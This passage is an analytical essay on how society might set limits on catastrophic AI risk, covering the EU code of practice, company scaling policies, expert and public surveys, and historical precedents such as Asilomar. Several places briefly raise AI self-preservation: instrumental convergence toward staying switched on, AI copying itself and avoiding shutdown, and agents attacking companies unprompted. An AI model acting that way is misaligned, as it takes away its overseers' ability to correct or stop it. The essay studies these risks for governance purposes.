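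The comparison with surgery is also weakest on consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, applies the point to himself in *Full speed ahead*, writing that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström lives to 65. He calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent". Bostrom accepts that no launch date is best for everyone, because people who are old, sick or poor should generally want powerful AI sooner than those who are healthy and comfortable.

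A defender of speed can answer that dying patients never consented to the delay either. The strength of this reply depends on whether endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. Gert thought it was, because he treated not causing harm as a moral rule and preventing harm as only an ideal for most people. Someone who rejects that distinction will find consent much less important. If the distinction holds, an elected government might consent for its citizens, but not for people in other countries, who would be in just as much danger.

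### What Europe's code requires

The European Union has come closest to writing a rule of this kind for AI. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models. These are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page still presented the code's safety chapter as a way to comply.

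A company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk (a large-scale risk from its model), using numbers or words such as "unlikely". It must also define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must leave a safety margin in case testers have underestimated the model, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk.

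The code lets each company decide which risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must decide in advance, so they cannot relax their limits just before a release. They can still relax them earlier if they record and explain the change. Ruth's company and Lena's could therefore both comply while applying very different limits.

### What the companies' policies require

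OpenAI defines unacceptable risk largely through capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. The company's leaders can overrule the advice of its internal safety group. OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach when it published another document in May to meet European and Californian law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the newer document defines systemic risk as a scenario in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. This definition gives a severity but no probability, whereas the British regulator, which also chose 50 deaths, set a maximum frequency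 for them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The policy sets thresholds for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, sabotage organisations that rely on the models, or automate research. The research threshold is the most precise and would be met, for example, if AI doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improve. For each threshold, the policy describes what Anthropic plans to do and what every frontier developer should do.

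Crossing a threshold does not always oblige Anthropic to stop. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that paused alone might leave the technology to careless ones. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it now promises to delay until it has a strong argument for safety. In other cases it may argue that the benefits justify the risks, partly because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must approve.

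This is closer to an expected-value calculation than to a fixed limit, and companies can abuse the argument from other companies' risks. If five companies are equally risky, each can say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, but if all five continue for that reason, none of the danger goes away. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers honesty about these constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

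### Why companies use capabilities instead of probabilities

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on a meeting of experts, recommends numerical estimates of risk where they are possible, because they are best practice in nuclear power and aviation. Those industries have long records of how often components fail, but AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a company would need about 30,000 independent releases without a catastrophe to show that the risk was below 0.01 percent. Where numerical estimates are not possible, the Oxford group recommends systematic modelling in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, concludes that severe hidden flaws in the goals of the company's models are "very unlikely", but a reader cannot tell whether that meets a limit of 1 percent.

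Testers can measure what a model does more easily than they can estimate what terrorists will do with it. A capability threshold therefore lets Ruth, Omar and Lena agree on a rule without agreeing about *p*. Sunstein calls agreements of this kind incompletely theorized.

A capability threshold still depends on probability, because whoever decides that a capability is acceptable with certain safeguards must assume how often those safeguards will fail and who will try to defeat them. If these assumptions are implicit, outsiders cannot challenge them. A threshold can also rank models wrongly by risk, since a strong model behind good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify.

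Capabilities are also not always easy to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out an earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current threshold has also been hard to assess. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier the company had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

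The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. And a cautious company should declare the threshold met before a model has clearly crossed it. But a standard is hard to apply if competent people can disagree about whether a company has already crossed the threshold.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks fit. Unless Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, an outsider cannot tell from the thresholds alone when a pause must begin or when it may end.

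## How far researchers and the public share the same fears, and why they differ

Ruth, Omar and Lena are invented, but real forecasters disagree far more than they do. In a 2022 tournament of AI experts and practised forecasters, one participant in twenty put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below one in a million, and one in twenty put it above 37 percent. Anyone who wants to base a standard on shared fears has to find out which fears people share. Several large surveys bear on this, but they seem at first to contradict one another.

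### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

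On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if companies and governments added no new protections. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 percent for concentration of power. The experts gave lower estimates for every risk if cost-effective protections were added, but these three stayed above 10 percent, as did the risks of environmental harm and of inequality and unemployment.

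"Catastrophe" here covered much more than extinction. It included any outcome that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina passed the cost threshold in 2005. The swarm of agents that Amodei worries about would therefore count even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues accept that these harms may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. In forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. An expert could give 20 percent under the broader definition and 0.1 percent under the stricter one without contradiction.

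Nor can readers add the 18 figures together. If each catastrophe had a 10 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 percent

If they could only happen together, the figure would be 10 percent. The true figure depends on how much they overlap, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts.

All the experts, whatever their specialism, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 23.5 percent chose concentration of power and 22.1 percent chose disinformation and influence. Random picks from the 24 risks would have given each one 12.5 percent, about half the leading risk's share. These experts agree that many outcomes are dangerous but disagree about which matters most. If a standard were built around one greatest evil, as Shklar's politics was, most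 of them would think it was the wrong one. They might find it easier to accept a short list of forbidden outcomes.

The experts agreed more about who should deal with the risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public who are subject to AI decisions usually received a 2 or a 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. For most risks, the ratings for general-purpose AI developers met Saeri and colleagues' standard for consensus, which required at least 90 percent of answers to fall within a point of the median and more than 60 percent to match it exactly.

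People with very different fears assign the work to the same companies, which gives some support to the claim that developers have a duty. But the rating combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. A company could score highly because it has the best engineers, and that alone does not give it a duty to act.

The percentages are best read as the opinions of concerned specialists. Many of the experts were volunteers, and people who offer to rate the risks of AI are probably more worried than their colleagues. The experts also rated their own fields, where they may be most alarmed. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

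### One main worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported a much calmer profession. The University College London team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4 percent named an existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or the loss of jobs (7.1 percent).

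The 3 percent figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she and her colleagues sorted them by hand, using their own judgement, and that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". A further 4 percent worried about aligning or controlling AI. Others wrote about superintelligent systems, unspecified dangers, or people losing their power to act. Adding these categories gives 12 percent at most, because the team could put one answer in several of them. The team might also have put a fear that terrorists will use AI to make a virus under "malicious use". The 3 percent therefore leaves out some people who fear a catastrophe, though they are a minority however the answers are counted.

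O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers with the British public. When choosing from a list of harms, both groups picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. This modestly supports Jonas's claim that people agree more readily about evils than about goods. However, the two groups agreed about harms that already happen, while the proposal depends on agreement about harms that nobody has seen.

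The survey is also old for this field. Respondents answered it two years before AI agents were attacking outside companies without being told to. Because of this, and because 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, their answers are poor evidence of what staff at frontier developers fear now.

### How the question changes the answer

A researcher might expect AI-generated lies to distort the next election, give human extinction a 5 percent chance, and want companies to slow down. If asked for her main worry, she would name disinformation and be among the 97 percent who did not name extinction. If asked for a probability, she would say 5 percent, and a newspaper could count her among researchers who see a serious risk of extinction. If asked about policy, she would join those calling for restraint. Her answers are consistent, but they would produce three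 very different headlines.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of those who answered one question gave a probability of at least 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. The share who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

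Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Researchers asked when machines would outperform people at every *task* gave a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the forecast reached 50 percent only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In another survey, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a 5 percent chance when asked for a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" instead, the estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Most people evidently do not have a precise number in mind, so a standard should not depend on the number they give in a questionnaire.

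Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer", and that some told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at everything. Such questions are legitimate if readers keep the assumption in mind, but headlines tend to omit it. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance if people build such a machine, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will, puts the overall chance of extinction by that route at 5 percent.

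His refusal illustrates a bigger problem, which is that researchers who decline a survey may think differently from those who answer. About 14 percent of the invited researchers took part. If half of those gave at least 5 percent, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. The true figure is probably at neither extreme, but a large sample cannot correct for sceptics who ignore the invitation. The London survey has the same weakness, with a response rate of 7.6 percent, though there the people most alarmed about extinction might just as easily have been the ones who didn't respond.

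On policy, Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten of the London team's respondents disagreed that AI should develop as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed. Those who disagreed outnumbered those who named existential risk by more than ten to one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, which makes the apparently large shift since 2024 uncertain. "Slowing or stopping" also groups a researcher who wants a three-month delay with one who wants a permanent ban.

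### Inside and outside the companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss AI systems that do AI research and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025: seven from frontier developers, four who had left such companies, nine academics, and five others. Twenty regarded the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

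Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on this subject or thought seriously about it, so the twenty out of 25 cannot represent researchers in general. The differences within the group are more informative. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they discussed the danger regularly, with their leaders' encouragement. One doctoral student said an academic who raised it might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

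*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic who attended a meeting on AI safety in October, traces this caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. According to the essay, academics still speculate less than others, but they now find it hard to name anything that AI will surely not be able to do soon. Some expect it to surpass people at every cognitive task, yet "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Jonas had people like this in mind when he argued for a duty to imagine, since they accept a forecast that many would find frightening but do nothing differently.

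O'Donovan and colleagues think that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than people further from it. The interviews suggest the reverse, since staff at frontier developers were the most convinced. Both findings can be true if closeness means different things. A researcher who publishes on image recognition is close to the science, but an engineer who uses an unreleased model every day has a closer view of what the next systems can do. That engineer may also have joined the company because she already believed in rapid progress, and the value of her shares may depend on it.

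Although these researchers shared a fear, they were divided over red lines for automated research. Almost all of them favoured greater transparency. One former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A forecaster pointed out that the more precisely anyone defines such a line, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. For instance, a developer could stay below a set test score while building a system that is dangerous in ways the test does not measure.

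### What Americans want

The American public is uneasy too, across party lines. An AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the speed is about right, and 8 percent think it is too slow (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026; reported in Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, but only about half gave it to promoting innovation.

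Support for particular policies depends on how they are described. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, summarised its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Data for Progress poll the same month, reported by Common Dreams, 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Voters may dislike the word "stop" but still accept a temporary halt with a stated purpose.

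*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86 percent of respondents in June backed a guaranteed off switch for AI. Few people would turn down a guarantee that requires no sacrifice, and respondents might have answered differently if it had meant a five-year delay in new medicines. Engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that they could switch off a very capable system. Majorities like these suggest that the public would support developers who bound themselves to keep control of AI, but they do not show how much people would give up for it. A standard that covered only loss of control would omit jobs, which Americans consider about equally important.

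### Why informed people go on disagreeing

Gert thought that people with the same facts could still disagree about predictions, and fears about AI are largely predictions. The experts in the Delphi study differed most about dangers with no historical record, such as misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and concentration of power. They could at least start from past losses when they assessed cybercrime.

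Without such a record, people start from different assumptions, and the same evidence can leave them far apart. Suppose one engineer initially gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. Both then read about an incident that is five times as likely to happen in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by five:

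- first engineer: 1 to 999 becomes 5 to 999, or about 0.5 percent
- second engineer: 1 to 9 becomes 5 to 9, or about 36 percent

Researchers and the public have both become more worried, and both have reasoned correctly. They would come to agree after seeing enough independent evidence, but the evidence that settles the question might be the catastrophe they fear.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which follows experts' forecasts about AI over time, found that about half of the variation came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Many experts could therefore move some way towards their colleagues' views without giving up anything they firmly believe.

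The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would change people's views of AI risk. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. They spent eight weeks explaining their reasons and looking for questions that might change each other's minds. Neither group's views changed much. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent.

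The participants identified questions whose answers could change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point. Their different expectations for the next few years explained little of the dispute. The sceptics thought that change would come slowly and that people would respond in time, whereas the concerned group thought that very capable systems with their own goals might be impossible to stop. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or well-being, the median was 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would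 do great harm and whether that harm would end in extinction.

More recent forecasts fit this explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts, at least on this measure. That does not mean they have become more afraid, because a person can expect a powerful system soon and also expect its developers to control it.

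Some experts have never encountered the arguments for worrying about AI. Of about a hundred AI professionals who answered an emailed survey, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on, because a machine that is switched off cannot achieve anything. The professionals who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Reading the arguments may have caused the worry, or worried people may have been more inclined to read them. Either way, an expert's scepticism is better evidence against an argument if the expert has studied it.

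Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, blames much disagreement about risk on group loyalty. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, he and his colleagues found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more sharply divided over climate change along cultural lines, but no more worried about it overall. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can affect her standing among her friends, so she has a motive to use her intelligence to defend the group's view. American voters had not divided over AI in this way by autumn 2026, but the academic who fears being called a crackpot has a similar motive, as does a company researcher whose colleagues all expect a breakthrough. The interviews cannot show how much of either person's opinion comes from the group and how much from evidence.

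Money also gives people reasons to misstate danger. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because investors like to hear that its product will change the world. Some interviewees thought that companies exaggerate for investors, and one company researcher thought that academics keep quiet for fear of losing funding. In the London survey, company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much, but Karanam found that company researchers were about as likely as academics to name existential risk. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could slow their own employers down, which makes it less likely that they were only advertising. However, they asked the government to help develop the tools, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. These financial interests are a good reason to check people's evidence, but they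 don't justify ignoring it.

### Whether extreme risks distract from present harms

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. On this view, the time a minister spends on extinction is taken from helping people whom a biased algorithm has refused a loan. If so, the extreme fears would be harmful even if rational.

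The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that possibility but no less worried about AI's present harms. The American polls also suggest that people can worry about both at once, since large majorities want the government to protect workers and to keep control of AI.

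However, the experiments did not measure ministers' time or research budgets, which are limited. Some safeguards address both kinds of harm. For example, outside testers who are allowed to examine a model for dangerous skills can also check it for discrimination. But a funder who must choose between a study of biased hiring and a study of deceptive AI has to compare the harms, which requires estimates of both, so a researcher can't avoid the comparison by refusing to estimate the extreme risk.

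### Whether to move towards people who disagree

The philosopher David Christensen imagined two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic and have both been right in the past, but one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Christensen thought that each should become much less confident in their answer, because neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake. A developer who gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance might likewise need to become much less confident if an equally informed colleague gives it 0.12 percent.

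It is not obvious where the middle is. The ordinary average of these two figures is about 10 percent. Averaging the odds on a multiplicative scale, which treats a change from 1 to 10 percent more like a change from 0.1 to 1 percent, gives

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7 percent

If a company may not accept a risk above 5 percent, whether it may release its model depends on which average it uses. The advice to "meet in the middle" does not specify which one.

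The other difficulty is deciding who counts as equally informed. In the institute's experiment, the concerned participants knew more about AI and the superforecasters had better records of prediction. Both are relevant, so each side had a reason to trust its own judgment. Other philosophers, including Thomas Kelly, add that it matters who reasoned better. If one friend divided the bill correctly, the evidence supported her answer from the start. But neither friend can tell this merely from how sure she feels, so both should at least check their arithmetic. Developers who disagree can do the same by exchanging test results and saying what would change their minds. They should lower their confidence if they cannot find the other side's mistake, but they need not arrive at the same estimate.

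Agreement deserves similar caution. The estimates that 241 language models produced for the risk from AI converged near 10 percent, which looks like impressive support for that figure. But developers train these models on much the same text, including the surveys and essays that made 10 percent a familiar number. They also often train one model on the outputs of another. If the errors of *n* estimates have an average correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of

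*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. The models could also share a bias towards moderate-sounding answers, which no number of additional models would correct. The same formula applies to human experts who read the same scenarios, though at least some of them have run experiments of their own.

### Who may decide which fears are justified

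A fear may be justified because the evidence supports it, or because it concerns a danger that nobody has the right to impose. Specialists are the best judges of the evidence. A vote cannot establish whether a model can design a virus, and AI is not unsafe just because 64 percent of Americans think it is moving too fast. But many specialists work for the companies involved, so outsiders must be able to repeat their tests and question their assumptions.

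Specialists have no special authority over which risks people should have to accept. An engineer may be right that a release carries a 0.5 percent risk of disaster, but her training does not qualify her to decide whether a fisherman in Senegal must accept it. He has a claim to be heard because he would suffer the harm, but Hansson recognized that giving a veto to everyone exposed would block almost everything. Some of the people exposed have also not been born yet.

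A fair procedure could give both groups a role. For example, several governments might choose a panel of a few hundred people at random, including some from countries that build no frontier AI. The panel would hear from worried and unworried specialists, compare the benefits with the dangers, and publish a limit, such as the 1 percent in the biology example, with its reasons. A separate group of specialists would then estimate whether a model exceeded the limit. Companies that disliked the limit would have more reason to respect it than if a rival had written it. The panel could still make a mistake, and whoever chose its witnesses would have considerable power over the outcome. It would also have to work quickly, since companies now release models within months of one another.

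Experts' risk estimates also depend on a prior value judgment about how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first planned to count any financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the figure to $100 billion during testing because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change was sensible, but it excluded losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and a different threshold would have changed the probabilities that the experts reported. The people who would bear the losses should therefore help define a catastrophe before specialists estimate how likely one is.

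## Cases in which scientists tried to turn a fear into a rule

Scientists have tried several times to restrict dangerous work in their own field without waiting for a government or a panel of citizens to do it. Four of the best-known attempts concern nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

### Keeping fission secret

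The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from the Nazis, feared nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, the reaction might sustain itself and release enormous energy. Two years later he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found the idea of secrecy alien.

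The discovery of uranium fission, which Szilard heard about in New York in January 1939, made his fear more credible. In a chain reaction, each fission must set off at least one more. Many neutrons are lost along the way, so whether a chain reaction was possible depended largely on how many neutrons each fission released. By mid-March, experiments at Columbia University suggested about two, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. (The true figure is about 2.5.) In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he and his colleague Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

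Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to accept a majority decision, and Szilard and Edward Teller opposed publishing. Niels Bohr joined them despite doubting that a bomb was feasible. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington joined too. Under their plan, authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Nobody could enforce the plan, although the editor of the main American physics journal was willing to help.

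The plan failed because a team in Paris, led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie, refused to join. In February Szilard had written to tell him that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. None came for weeks, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. A telegram arrived around the end of March, and they turned the proposal down. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a single letter that had already appeared in a journal. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read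 a mistaken news report that Americans had announced the same discovery.

On April 22, 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt succeeded a year later. In June 1940, with France collapsing, the American physicist Gregory Breit used his seat on a National Academy of Sciences committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee had stopped American publication of anything sensitive, without government involvement. Fermi had already reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong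 and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible. Szilard was not trying to prevent all such weapons, and his fear of a German bomb was a reason both for secrecy and for America to look into building a bomb of its own.

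### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that the altered bacteria would escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance. They had little evidence, and nobody had fallen ill, but the usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut.

In July 1974, Paul Berg, David Baltimore and nine other American scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues everywhere to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the moratorium covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. No one had the power to enforce it, and many scientists protested.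 Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that it was "universally observed".

The moratorium was to last only until scientists had assessed the hazards. About 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced it with graded containment, under which more dangerous experiments required stronger barriers. Some barriers were physical, ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The conference also recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments.

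The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. Institutions had to follow them to receive NIH funding, and NIH (2026) still describes this as a condition. Private companies without NIH funding could legally ignore them. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as tests showed that the weakened bacteria survived poorly and that the feared experiments were less dangerous than many had supposed. By the early 1980s, most of this research needed few special precautions. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy for all biohazards.

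Asilomar has become a model of responsible science, but critics object to how its organisers chose the questions and the participants. They concentrated on laboratory accidents and left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes those present as an "elite group" of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had no comparable say, although an accident might have harmed them first. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

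The organisers could answer that a conference of a few days had a better chance of agreeing on laboratory safety than on the future of human genetics. That is a reasonable defence of the narrow agenda, since biologists could test whether bacteria survived in the gut. It justifies the guest list less well, because laypeople later proved able to follow the evidence and did not simply ban what they feared. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. After months of hearings, the board let the work proceed with extra safeguards.

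### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations public health agencies should watch for. Critics feared that such a virus would escape and start a pandemic. Influenza researchers paused this work voluntarily for about a year, but they did not reach a lasting agreement.

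The dispute intensified in 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That July, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease.

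The two sides had the same accident records but estimated the danger very differently. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leader of the Cambridge group, and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance that such work would start a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 percent per laboratory per year. Fouchier calculated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times as high. Critics had mostly used averages from many laboratories, whereas Fouchier lowered his estimate to account for extra precautions such as vaccinating his staff. An average can overstate the risk at a careful laboratory, though every laboratory has a motive to believe that it is careful.

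The scientists did not agree, so the government made the rule. In October 2014 it stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, goes further by prohibiting federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven results, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if "significant negative societal consequences" could follow. Scientists must state in writing whether their work qualifies. An independent body reviews doubtful proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The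 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar controls, and a ban on privately funded work would need a new law.

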